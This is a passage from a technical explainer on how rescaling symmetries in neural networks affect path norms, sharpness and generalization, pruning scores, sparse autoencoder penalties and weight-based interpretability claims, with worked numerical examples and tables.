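The bound's remaining looseness comes from other simplifications. The bound allows for an input that turns on every path at once, with no cancellation between positive and negative contributions. A max-pooling neuron with nine inputs passes on only one of them, but the norm counts the paths through all nine. Gonon and colleagues suggest weighting paths by how often they are on. They also suggest other norms, such as the much smaller L2 path norm.

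The L2 path norm was about 250 for the ResNet with 18 layers and 110 for the one with 34, but 2.0 × 10⁸ for 50 layers and 8.9 × 10¹⁰ for 152. Deeper ResNets usually classify new images better, so the much larger norms at 50 and 152 layers accompany better classification, the opposite of the depth result of Jiang and colleagues.

Gonon and colleagues also removed weights from ResNet-18 in 19 rounds, retraining it after each one. Each round cut the L1 path norm by a factor of roughly 3 to 10, and the final value was about 10¹⁷. The smaller network was more accurate than the original for the first 11 rounds and less accurate after that, even though the path norm kept falling, so a lower norm did not always mean a better network. The final bound was still far too high to be useful.

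### Adaptive sharpness in larger networks

A close relative of adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change to a fraction of its size, did best in the 2019 comparison. Kwon and colleagues also found that adaptive sharpness predicts generalization better than ordinary sharpness, but their evidence came from small image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness in more modern settings.

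One test used 56 vision transformers (image networks built on the attention mechanism) with the same architecture, all trained from scratch on ImageNet. They differed in weight decay, dropout, the use of altered training images and the use of a method that skips random layers during training. For each network, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed every weight by up to 0.2% of its size, in whichever way raised the training loss most. Comparing networks of one architecture on the same training images should have made prediction easier than in the earlier studies, which mixed depths and widths.

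The correlation between this measure and test error was close to zero or negative, including on images from sources other than the training set. Where it was negative, the sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

They also fine-tuned the pretrained models CLIP, for images and text, and BERT, for language, on new tasks. Across all their experiments, adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It tended to follow training settings such as the learning rate, which helps generalization in some cases and harms it in others. This would explain why the sign of the correlation changes between experiments. A link with the learning rate is not surprising, since gradient descent with large steps cannot settle where the curvature is too high.

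These results are hard to blame on rescaling of single weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that multiplying some weights and dividing others leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged whenever it leaves the network's output unchanged. (In transformers one of these symmetries is only approximate, because the activation function is a smooth relative of ReLU.)

But adaptive sharpness still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's outputs. Suppose a classifier has one weight and one training example, and its score for the correct class is 1. With the usual classification loss, lowering the weight by 10% raises the loss by about 0.028. If the weight is ten times larger, the score is 10, and lowering the weight by 10% raises the loss by only 0.00008. Adaptive sharpness is then about 360 times lower, even though the classification is the same.

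Multiplying a network's outputs by a positive constant changes the outputs, unlike rescaling a hidden neuron, but it doesn't change how many images the network classifies correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations after dividing each network's outputs by their spread. The correlations for the 56 transformers were poor with or without this step.

In their last experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple model in which they knew what determines generalization. Different definitions of sharpness showed completely different trends in this model, and the right definition depended heavily on the data. Requiring invariance rules out some definitions but does not determine which of the others to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues also say that the effect of realistic data is not well understood.

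### Removing more than the scale

One reply is that adaptive sharpness fails in transformers because it removes too few of their symmetries. An attention layer compares two items by multiplying query weights by key weights. Besides rescaling these weights, you can mix the queries with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the keys without changing the product.

Measuring changes relative to single weights cancels a separate factor for each weight, but it doesn't cancel mixing. For example, let the query weights be (1, 1) and the key weights (1, 1), so that their products add up to 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. Mixing can turn them into (1, 4) and (−2, 1), which give 1·(−2) + 4·1 = 2. The layer still computes the same thing, but if the loss is half the squared error with target 2, the trace of the relative Hessian rises from 4 to 40.

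The 2025 paper *Hide and Seek* proposed a measure called geodesic sharpness for this case. It treats each set of equivalent weight settings as one point and measures distances between those points. The paper reports that geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly with generalization in transformers than adaptive sharpness does. The result is promising but needs independent tests on other sets of networks, because the path norm's success with depth disappeared when the networks changed.

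The 2026 papers on this idea are mostly theoretical. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the argument that transformers need sharpness measures defined on a quotient, a space in which equivalent weight settings count as one point. Its own result for transformers describes training on such a space and holds only under several conditions on the symmetries and the gradient noise.

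*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments on simple networks with a quadratic form, where the quotient can be written explicitly. Curvature measured on the quotient accounted for the course of training better than raw curvature did. The experiments did not test whether it predicts generalization, and the paper describes reliable estimates for more general networks as an open challenge.

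*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a solution, in a sense defined on the quotient, then the solution must be flat on the quotient. This flatness limits how strongly the output responds to the input, which leads to a bound on generalization. According to the paper, where flatness does correlate with generalization, it is still unclear whether raw or symmetry-reduced flatness is responsible.

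### Choosing which weights to remove

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. The usual method removes the weights closest to zero, but rescaling can change which weights those are. Gonon and colleagues (2024) derived an alternative from their bound on how much two networks' outputs can differ.

That bound is proportional to the path distance between the networks. It holds for any pruning because setting a weight to zero never reverses its sign. Removing one weight sets every path product through it to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the path distance is the sum of the absolute path products through that weight. Gonon and colleagues use this sum as the weight's score and remove the weights with the lowest scores.

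In the running example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂), the two methods rank the weights very differently.

| Weight | Size | Size after rescaling A by 1/10 | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A | 3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| x₂ → A | 4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| A → output | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| x₂ → B | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B → output | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If you had to remove two of these weights and chose the smallest by magnitude, you would remove the 1 and the 2 from the original network. This cuts off both neurons, so the network always returns 0. In the rescaled version, you would remove the 0.3 and the 0.4, which leaves 6·ReLU(x₂). The path scores are the same in both versions, so if you chose by path score, you would remove two of the three weights that score 6.

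If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, removing several weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores. For x₁ → A and B → output, the sum is 12, and removing them reaches this limit at (1, 1), where the output falls from 20 to 8. The scores of B's two weights also sum to 12, but removing both lowers the output only to 14, because they lie on the same path and the sum counts that path twice.

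One backward pass is enough to score every weight, as with the L2 path norm. This took 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18, compared with about 3 milliseconds for reading the weight sizes.

The path score does not depend on the data, so pruning by it can keep a useless connection, such as the one in the earlier network for |x| between two neurons that are never on together. A score based on the loss avoids this mistake. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) scores a weight by half its square times the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. This is half the weight's diagonal entry in the relative Hessian, so it is also invariant, and it is zero for the useless connection.

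In practice, estimates of this score can still depend on how the weights are scaled. Large networks have too many second derivatives to compute exactly, so Gonon and colleagues estimated them from the Hessian's response to a random vector of 1s and −1s. In the one-neuron example c·ReLU(ax), the true score of a is 0.5 at every minimum. A single random vector gives an estimate of 0 or 1 at (a, c) = (1, 1), but −49.5 or 50.5 at (10, 0.1). The estimates average 0.5 at both points, but rescaling makes the error of each one a hundred times larger.

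To compare pruning by path score with pruning by weight size, Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet and removed between 10% and 80% of its weights at once. They then reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained them again. In a third condition, they rescaled the trained network before pruning by weight size, multiplying randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096 and dividing the weights that follow by the same factor. Before pruning, the network's accuracy was 67.7%.

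| Weights removed | By path score, with or without rescaling | By size | By size after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

On the weights as training left them, pruning by size gave higher accuracy than pruning by path score at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Gonon and colleagues describe the accuracies as similar, and they used training settings that others had chosen for pruning by size. The figures have no error bars, so these small differences may not mean much.

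Rescaling made pruning by size much worse when it removed at least 40% of the weights. The choice of which weights to remove must be the cause, because all the networks were retrained from the original early values, not the rescaled ones. Dividing a channel's outgoing weights by 4,096 makes almost all of them look negligible, so pruning by size probably removed whole channels that the network needed. Factors this large test the effect of deliberate tampering. Ordinary training had already left ResNet-18 at a scale where weight size was a good guide to which weights it could lose.

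## Which networks have the symmetry

ResNet-18 uses ReLU, but most current language models do not. According to *Prox* (2026), gated designs have largely replaced ReLU and GELU in the feed-forward layers of language models, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. In these models, whether a weight's size is arbitrary depends on which component it belongs to.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

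GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It breaks the symmetry because GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Doubling a GELU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights therefore changes the output.

This gives the size of the incoming weights a meaning. If you rescale a GELU neuron by λ, its contribution goes from being proportional to GELU(z) to being proportional to

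GELU(λz)/λ = z·Φ(λz).

GELU(λz)/λ is almost ReLU(z) for very large λ and almost the straight line z/2 for very small λ. On the same inputs, a GELU neuron with large incoming weights switches on sharply, while one with small incoming weights and a small bias hardly bends, and an explanation can cite that difference. Far from zero, though, GELU is so close to ReLU that the symmetry nearly holds. For example, GELU(20) and twice GELU(10) differ by less than 10⁻²¹.

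*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which linear changes before an activation function can be undone after it. ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, both allow positive rescaling and reordering. GELU and the sigmoid allow only reordering. Zhao and colleagues add that with tanh, another S-shaped function, you can reverse the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together.

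### Gated feed-forward layers

In a gated layer, each hidden channel (the counterpart of a neuron) has two sets of incoming weights. In SwiGLU, the most common version, a channel with up weights u, gate weights g and down weight d contributes

d · (u·x) · SiLU(g·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The up branch doesn't pass through an activation function, so you can multiply u by any non-zero number c and divide d by c. Unlike in a ReLU network, c can be negative. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives this rule with a separate factor for every channel.

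Suppose u·x = 3, g·x = 1 and d = 2. SiLU(1) is about 0.73, so the channel's value is 2.19 and its contribution is 4.39. Rescaling by c = −10 changes the value to −21.9 and the down weight to −0.2, but the contribution is still 4.39. So even the sign of a channel's value is arbitrary. A claim that a channel is strongly negative on legal texts depends on the sign and size of the channel's down weights.

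The gate weights have no such freedom, because SiLU(2) is 1.76 and twice SiLU(1) is 1.46. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that a SwiGLU layer has as many free factors as a ReLU layer with the same number of hidden units, but they act on the up and down weights. The norm of a channel's up weights times the norm of its down weights is an invariant, much as incoming norm times outgoing norm is in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. (In attention layers, products of query and key weights play a similar role, and Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, builds a measure on them.)

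The rescaling still matters for training, because it changes the gradients. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the gradients for the up and down weights scale in opposite directions. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested the effect on a 48-layer SwiGLU language model with 63.3 million weights. With rescaled weights, ordinary training reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 34.78 points higher than SAGGS+P, an alternative training method. Each configuration had only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

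### Normalization

Batch normalization takes a neuron's weighted sum, subtracts its mean m over a batch, divides by its standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β. Dividing by s cancels the scale of the neuron's incoming weights, which adds a second free number per neuron.

Even the product of incoming and outgoing norms is then arbitrary. Neuron A from the running example has incoming weights 3 and 4 and outgoing weight 2. Suppose that its sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 5 over the data, and that γ = 1 and β = 0.

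| | Original | Incoming weights multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 3, 4 | 30, 40 |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 5 | 50 |
| Incoming norm × outgoing weight | 10 | 100 |
| Folded incoming weights | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Folded incoming norm × outgoing weight | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows show the remedy. After training, m and s are fixed numbers, so you can fold the whole operation into the neuron's weights and bias:

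w → γw/s and b → γ(b − m)/s + β.

The folded network is an ordinary ReLU network with one free scaling factor per neuron, and the earlier invariants apply to it. Software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the freedom to rescale the unfolded incoming weights is very slightly inexact.

Language models usually normalize each word's vector separately. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Layer normalization also subtracts the average coordinate before dividing and adds a learned offset at the end.

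Because a weight matrix usually comes straight after the gains, only the product of each gain and the weight applied to that coordinate matters. A gain of 5 and a weight of 0.2 have the same effect as a gain of 1 and a weight of 1. To remove this freedom, you set all the gains to 1 and multiply each weight by the original gain of its input coordinate, in every matrix that takes the normalized vector as input, such as both the gate and up matrices of a gated layer. Any offsets go into the biases. The division by the root mean square has to stay because it depends on the input.

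Folding can change the cosine between two neurons' incoming weights, as rescaling neuron P did in the earlier example. The folded weights describe how the neurons respond to the normalized vector, so they are the weights to compare.

### The residual stream

In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, and later layers read from it. The connection that carries a coordinate past a layer has a fixed weight of 1. Rescaling would change that weight to λᵥ/λᵤ, which must equal 1, so the coordinate needs the same factor before and after the layer. Godfrey and colleagues give the general condition that layers joined by residual connections must all undergo the same transformation.

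In a ResNet, each channel of the stream can still have its own factor, shared by all the blocks along that stretch, and the neurons inside a block keep their separate factors. RMSNorm is more restrictive. Doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) raises the root mean square from 3.54 to 5.10. If you then halve the first gain to compensate, both normalized coordinates fall to 69% of their old values. For (4, 3), they fall to 59%. No fixed change to the next weights can correct both cases, so the coordinates of the stream can't have separate scales. You can multiply the whole stream by one positive number, because RMSNorm cancels it (again apart from a small constant).

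Other changes to the stream remain possible. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that you can reorder its coordinates and flip their signs if every layer and gain changes to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses rotations of the whole vector, which are possible because they leave its root mean square unchanged. A rotation spreads the content of one coordinate over many, so whether a single coordinate has a large value depends on the choice of axes.

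Godfrey and colleagues found that rotating the axes in a ResNet-50 reduced the number of units with a recognizable meaning. When they removed the activation function from the residual output, rotation no longer reduced that number. Individual neurons may therefore be natural units of explanation where a ReLU acts on them, but not in a residual stream without one.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

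Researchers often explain language models with features that they extract using a second, much simpler network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector x of a model's internal values and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, which ideally stands for one recognizable concept. A feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when the feature is on. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction the feature adds to the output. A transcoder has the same form, but it approximates a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

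Both are ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so they have the rescaling symmetry even if the language model uses GELU or SwiGLU. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits with ReLU transcoders that each have 163,840 features and therefore 163,840 free rescaling factors.

A feature with activation 8 and decoder norm 0.5 adds a vector of length 4. After rescaling by 1/10, the activation is 0.8 and the decoder norm is 5, and the feature still adds the same vector. But raising the activation by 1 to see what the feature does moves the output by 0.5 in the first version and by 5 in the second. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns about this difference and recommends reporting the decoder norms.

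Connections between features have the same problem. To measure how strongly one transcoder feature feeds a later one, you can take the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. Rescaling the two features by λ₁ and λ₂ multiplies this number by λ₂/λ₁, just as rescaling two hidden neurons multiplies the weight between them.

### How the decoder can evade an L1 penalty

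The rescaling also undermines the L1 penalty, the usual way of keeping features sparse. This penalty adds a constant times the sum of the activations to the reconstruction error. If you divide every encoder weight and bias by 10 and multiply the decoder vectors by 10, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls to a tenth without any feature switching off. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) described this problem in an older method for finding sparse features and concluded that a limit on scale was necessary.

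*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a one-feature example. The feature has to reconstruct the number 1, and the penalty constant is 1, so with activation f and decoder weight d, the loss is (1 − df)² + f. The paper uses d = 1, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

| Decoder weight d | Best activation | Reconstruction | Loss |
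|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.0975 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.995 | 0.00998 |

With d = 1, the penalty reduces the reconstruction to half the correct value, an effect known as shrinkage. A larger decoder weight removes the shrinkage, but only by making the penalty too weak to encourage sparsity.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. At first they reset the lengths after each training step, which discarded part of the step that Adam, their optimizer, had calculated. They got a small but real improvement by removing the part of the gradient along each decoder vector before the step.

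Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the second remedy, which leaves the decoder norms free and multiplies each activation in the penalty by its decoder norm:

penalty = constant × Σ fᵢ·‖dᵢ‖.

Rescaling a feature divides one factor of the penalty and multiplies the other by the same amount, so the penalty doesn't change. In the one-feature example, the loss becomes (1 − df)² + df for positive d, and its minimum is 0.75 whatever d is. Scaling up the decoder weights no longer avoids the penalty, but the shrinkage remains.

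For any ReLU SAE with non-zero decoder vectors, rescaling those vectors to length 1 leaves this loss unchanged and turns the weighted penalty into the ordinary one. The two remedies therefore have the same best solutions, so any advantage of the second must come from how training proceeds. The Anthropic researchers believed the second remedy was their most important change since 2023, but they had not tested every change separately.

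After training, they converted the SAE anyway to the standard scale where every outgoing (decoder) norm is 1. This scale is better justified in an SAE than in a general network, because a feature's activation then equals the length of the vector it adds, which rescaling does not change. A long vector can still have little effect if later layers are insensitive to its direction.

### Newer designs and current practice

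Many newer SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which returns its input above a threshold θ and zero otherwise. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists Anthropic and the Gemma Scope collection as users of JumpReLU. JumpReLU keeps the symmetry because each feature has its own θ, which you can rescale along with the feature's encoder weights and bias. A fixed threshold would break the symmetry.

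Converting a JumpReLU SAE to unit decoder norm can switch features off if the threshold isn't rescaled too. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, an encoder sum of 1.5 and a decoder norm of 0.5. The conversion lowers the sum to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off. Halving the threshold to 0.5 as well keeps it on. *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes the threshold when it folds a rescaling of the inputs into the SAE. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies a weighted penalty to JumpReLU SAEs and gives a formula for converting them to unit norm, but the printed formula omits the threshold. The code may handle it separately.

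A penalty that counts the active features doesn't need either remedy, because rescaling doesn't change the count. This probably explains why JumpReLU SAEs reached the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity without fixed decoder norms, as a footnote in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports.

TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations, so rescaling one feature can change which ones they keep. If two features have activations 5 and 4 and k is 1, doubling the second feature's encoder weights and bias raises its activation to 8, and the SAE keeps it instead of the first. Only rescaling all features by the same factor is harmless, so converting a trained TopK SAE to unit norms feature by feature can change its output. In a later Transformer Circuits Thread post comparing SAE designs, Anthropic researchers left the decoder norms free for gated SAEs but not for TopK SAEs.

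Most current work ends up with unit-norm decoders, but the normalization happens at different stages. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) and *PhysSAE* (2026) normalize during training. *Llama Scope* (2024) does so afterwards, so that a decoder vector gives only a feature's direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does both. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) notes that with unit-norm decoder vectors, a penalty on squared weights acts only on the encoder, so the choice can also affect other parts of training.

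However, a downloaded SAE may not follow the convention. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that the ReLU SAEs released with SAEBench, a collection for testing SAEs, have decoder norms between 0.45 and 0.74 for one small language model. Two features with equal activations could therefore add vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of 1.6.

Researchers can apply the same convention to a language model's own neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) normalizes the output weights of each feed-forward neuron and multiplies its activation by the original norm.

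Even when an SAE's own scale is fixed, the features it finds can depend on the scales of the model's neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the 512 hidden neurons of a transformer layer that uses ReLU. Rescaling one neuron by 100 would leave the transformer's output unchanged but multiply that neuron's squared reconstruction error by 10,000. Training a new SAE would then mainly reduce that neuron's error, and the SAE could find different features. Dividing all the activations by one constant, as Anthropic and Gemma Scope do, can't prevent this because it doesn't change the neurons' relative sizes. SAEs trained on the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer avoid the problem because the stream's coordinates can't be rescaled separately.

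## Which weight quantities an explanation can cite

A claim about what a ReLU network computes, or how it computes it, has to stay true when you rescale the network, which limits the numbers that can support the claim. The table shows this for the running example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂), by giving values before and after rescaling neuron A by 1/10. Values that depend on the input are computed at (1, 1). The Hessian is for half the squared error on that single example with target 20, so both versions are at a minimum.

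| Quantity | Original | A rescaled | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight, A → output | 2 | 20 | Claims about training, or comparisons on a stated scale |
| A's incoming norm | 5 | 0.5 | The same |
| A's total norm (sum of squares, incoming and outgoing) | 29 | 400.25 | How heavily weight decay penalizes A |
| A's incoming norm × outgoing norm | 10 | 10 | How sharply the function bends at A's boundary (one hidden layer) |
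| Signs of A's weights | all positive | all positive | Whether a connection raises or lowers the next sum |
| Zero pattern | only x₁ → B is zero | the same | Which inputs cannot reach a neuron |
| Path product, x₂ → A → output | 8 | 8 | The output's response along that path while it is on |
| Cosine between incoming weights of A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | Whether two neurons respond to similar inputs (first hidden layer) |
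| A's switching boundary | 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 | the same line | Where A switches on |
| A's activation | 7 | 0.7 | Comparisons between inputs for the same neuron |
| A's activation × outgoing weight | 14 | 14 | What A adds to the output for this input |
| Weight × gradient of the output, x₁ → A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | The effect of a small percentage change |
| Fall in output when A is set to zero | 14 | 14 | What the output loses without A for this input |
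| Hessian trace | 130 | 873.49 | How gradient descent behaves at this point |

Some quantities that fail the test still support narrower claims. You can say that A responds twice as strongly to (2, 2) as to (1, 1), because that ratio is the same in both versions. Whether A is more active than B at (1, 1) depends on the version, so you can't claim that it is. B's activation there is 1, which is below A's in the original network and above A's in the rescaled one.

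Some quantities that pass can still change in deeper networks when you rescale a neighbouring layer. These include norm products, cosines, and activation times outgoing weight if the weight leads to another hidden neuron. In the earlier network with R = ReLU(P + Q), rescaling R by 10 multiplies by 10 what P and Q each add to R's sum. P's share of the sum doesn't change, and neither does its effect on the final output.

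Invariant quantities can also conflict. At (1, 1), weight times gradient correctly predicts that removing the weight from x₁ to A lowers the output by 6. At (1, −0.5), it again predicts a drop of 6, but the output falls only from 2 to 0, because A switches off when its sum becomes negative. Rescaling changes neither the prediction nor the result, so the symmetry doesn't determine whether an explanation should cite the effect of a small change or the effect of removal.

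Rescaling can also change the effect of removing a neuron, depending on the value that replaces its activation. Setting A to zero has the same effect in both versions, and so does setting it to its average over a dataset, because the average scales with the activation. But setting A to the fixed value 1 lowers the output at (1, 1) from 20 to 8 in the original network and raises it to 26 in the rescaled one.

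### Weight-level explanations of real networks

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) present techniques for picturing individual weights and putting them in context. They compare understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the assembly instructions, and write that the weights are ultimately "the fundamental thing you want to understand".

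Comparing weights to compiled instructions fits the rescaling symmetry quite well, since a compiler can also turn one program into many different sets of instructions. But the symmetry makes some features of a picture of weights arbitrary. In a convolutional ReLU network, rescaling multiplies all the weights from one channel to another by the same factor. If the weights at three neighbouring positions are −1, 2 and −1, rescaling can make them −10, 20 and −10, which still pick out a thin line. An explanation based on the shape of this pattern therefore still holds after rescaling, but one that compares the brightness of two input channels' patterns does not, unless the channels are on a standard scale.

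*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee and colleagues, studies neurons that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starts. In two GPT-2 models and one Pythia model, these universal neurons typically had larger total norms than other neurons in the same layer. Because training used weight decay, Gurnee and colleagues infer from the large norms that these neurons are important.

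In a ReLU network, rescaling could reverse a ranking by total norm. In the running example, B's total of 37 is larger than A's 29 before the rescaling but smaller than A's 400.25 after it. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which lacks rescaling symmetry, so this objection does not apply to them.

The step from a large norm to importance still needs an argument, and weight decay provides one. Suppose training has settled at a minimum of the loss plus μ/2 times the sum of squared weights. For a neuron with outgoing weights v, the gradient of the loss is then −μv. Shrinking v by a small fraction t changes it by −tv, which raises the loss by about

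tμ‖v‖².

If one neuron has twice the squared outgoing norm of another, shrinking its outgoing weights by 1% raises the loss about twice as much. The same argument works for incoming weights and with any activation function. In a ReLU network, it would hold for the trained weights but not for a rescaled copy, which is no longer at a minimum of the loss plus the weight penalty.

The link is weaker in practice because training usually stops before the weights settle, and because AdamW, a common choice for language models, scales the penalty on each squared weight by that weight's typical gradient size. The claim about universal neurons can still be made as an inference from how the models were trained. Deleting the neurons would test their importance more directly.

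Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons have large negative biases, which make them fire less often. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the size of its bias, but not the bias's sign or how often the neuron is on. In the first hidden layer, dividing the bias by the norm of the incoming weights removes the arbitrary scale. For ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10), the result is −2 however the neuron is rescaled, and the boundary where the neuron switches on is at distance 2 from the origin.

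*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), by Stolfo and colleagues, explains how some neurons with large weight norms affect a model's confidence but hardly affect which token (a word or part of a word) it predicts. At the end of the model, layer normalization divides the residual stream by its size, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for each token. This matrix maps certain directions, called its effective null space, to nearly zero. The neurons, called "entropy neurons", write mostly in these directions.

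Suppose the stream has two coordinates, (12, 9), and only the first affects the scores. Layer normalization, leaving out the step that subtracts the average, divides by the length, 15, which gives 0.8 for the first coordinate. If a neuron adds 7 to the second coordinate, the length becomes 20 and the first coordinate falls to 0.6. Every score shrinks by a quarter, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same but the probability is spread more evenly across them.

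Stolfo and colleagues find these neurons by calculating the fraction of a neuron's norm that lies in the null space. For outgoing weights (3, 4), with the second direction in the null space, the fraction is 0.8. It is still 0.8 for (30, 40), so this explanation would still hold after rescaling, even in a ReLU model. The neurons with the largest fractions also had the largest effects through layer normalization, which is better evidence than the norm alone.

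Parameter decomposition is a way to look for mechanisms in a network's weights. A natural approach is to split the weight vector θ into a sum of parts, one for each mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, introduces a version that uses attributions, which estimate how much each part contributes to an output.

If θ = p + q, rescaling turns this into Dθ = Dp + Dq, where D contains the rescaling factors, so every member of the class can be split in the same way. An attribution that multiplies each weight in a part by its gradient and sums the results is also invariant, for the same reason as the weight-times-gradient row in the table.

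The search for the parts is more vulnerable to rescaling. Suppose a method penalizes the squared distance between the original weights and the sum of the parts. In the running example before rescaling, an error of 0.1 in A's outgoing weight changes the output at (1, 1) by 0.7, while the same error in one of A's incoming weights changes it by 0.2. After rescaling, errors of 0.1 in these weights change the output by 0.07 and 2. The penalty is the same for both errors in both versions, so the method could find different parts in networks that work the same way. Rescaling also affects penalties on the size of a part, but it doesn't affect the rank of a weight matrix, because multiplying rows and columns by positive numbers preserves rank.

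A set of parts can still describe the mechanisms after rescaling, but the method may choose different parts. Running it on several rescaled copies of the network and comparing the results would be a simple check. The same check applies to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a later method by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey. The evidence for the first method comes from three toy models, and Braun and colleagues list improving the attributions and reducing the computation required among the next steps.

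### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Rescaling preserves a ReLU network's output for every input. Other changes to the weights preserve it only for the inputs in a dataset, and they can alter even the quantities that pass the test above. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose removing these degrees of freedom as well, arguing that weights that don't affect the computation hide the structure researchers want to find.

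They describe three sources of freedom:

- The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, so that some are weighted sums of others.
- The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent.
- Several ReLU neurons may be on for exactly the same inputs in the dataset, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronization.

Synchronized neurons can be mixed as long as the next layer undoes the mixing. Mixing s of them involves up to s² free numbers, and rescaling accounts for only s of those. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call rescaling the trivial case, in which each neuron is synchronized only with itself.

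In the running example, A and B are synchronized if both inputs are always positive. You can then replace B with the sum of A and B and adjust the outgoing weights:

f(x) = −4·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(3x₁ + 5x₂).

At (1, 1) this gives −28 + 48 = 20, as before, and the two networks agree for all positive inputs. But A, which used to add 14, now subtracts 28. The networks differ outside the data, for example at (−1, 0.5), where the original returns 3 and the new one returns 0.

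Deleting A affects the two networks differently even on the data, because the output at (1, 1) falls by 14 in one and rises by 28 in the other. If you want to predict the effects of such edits, you need to distinguish the two networks. If you want to describe what the layer does on positive inputs, it is more useful to say that it computes 6x₁ + 14x₂, which is true of both.

To decide which degrees of freedom to remove, Bushnaq and colleagues define a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original network's. They adapt the local learning coefficient by measuring it at a chosen tolerance instead of letting the tolerance shrink to zero, and they define the effective parameter count as twice this coefficient.

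The tolerance can change the parameter count. For example, a single weight w might have loss 0.0001w² + w⁴. At w = 0.1 the w⁴ term is a hundred times larger than the w² term, and at w = 0.001 it is a hundred times smaller. The weight therefore counts as about half a parameter at a coarse tolerance and as a whole one at a fine tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify a tolerance, but suggest that it could match the variation between training runs.

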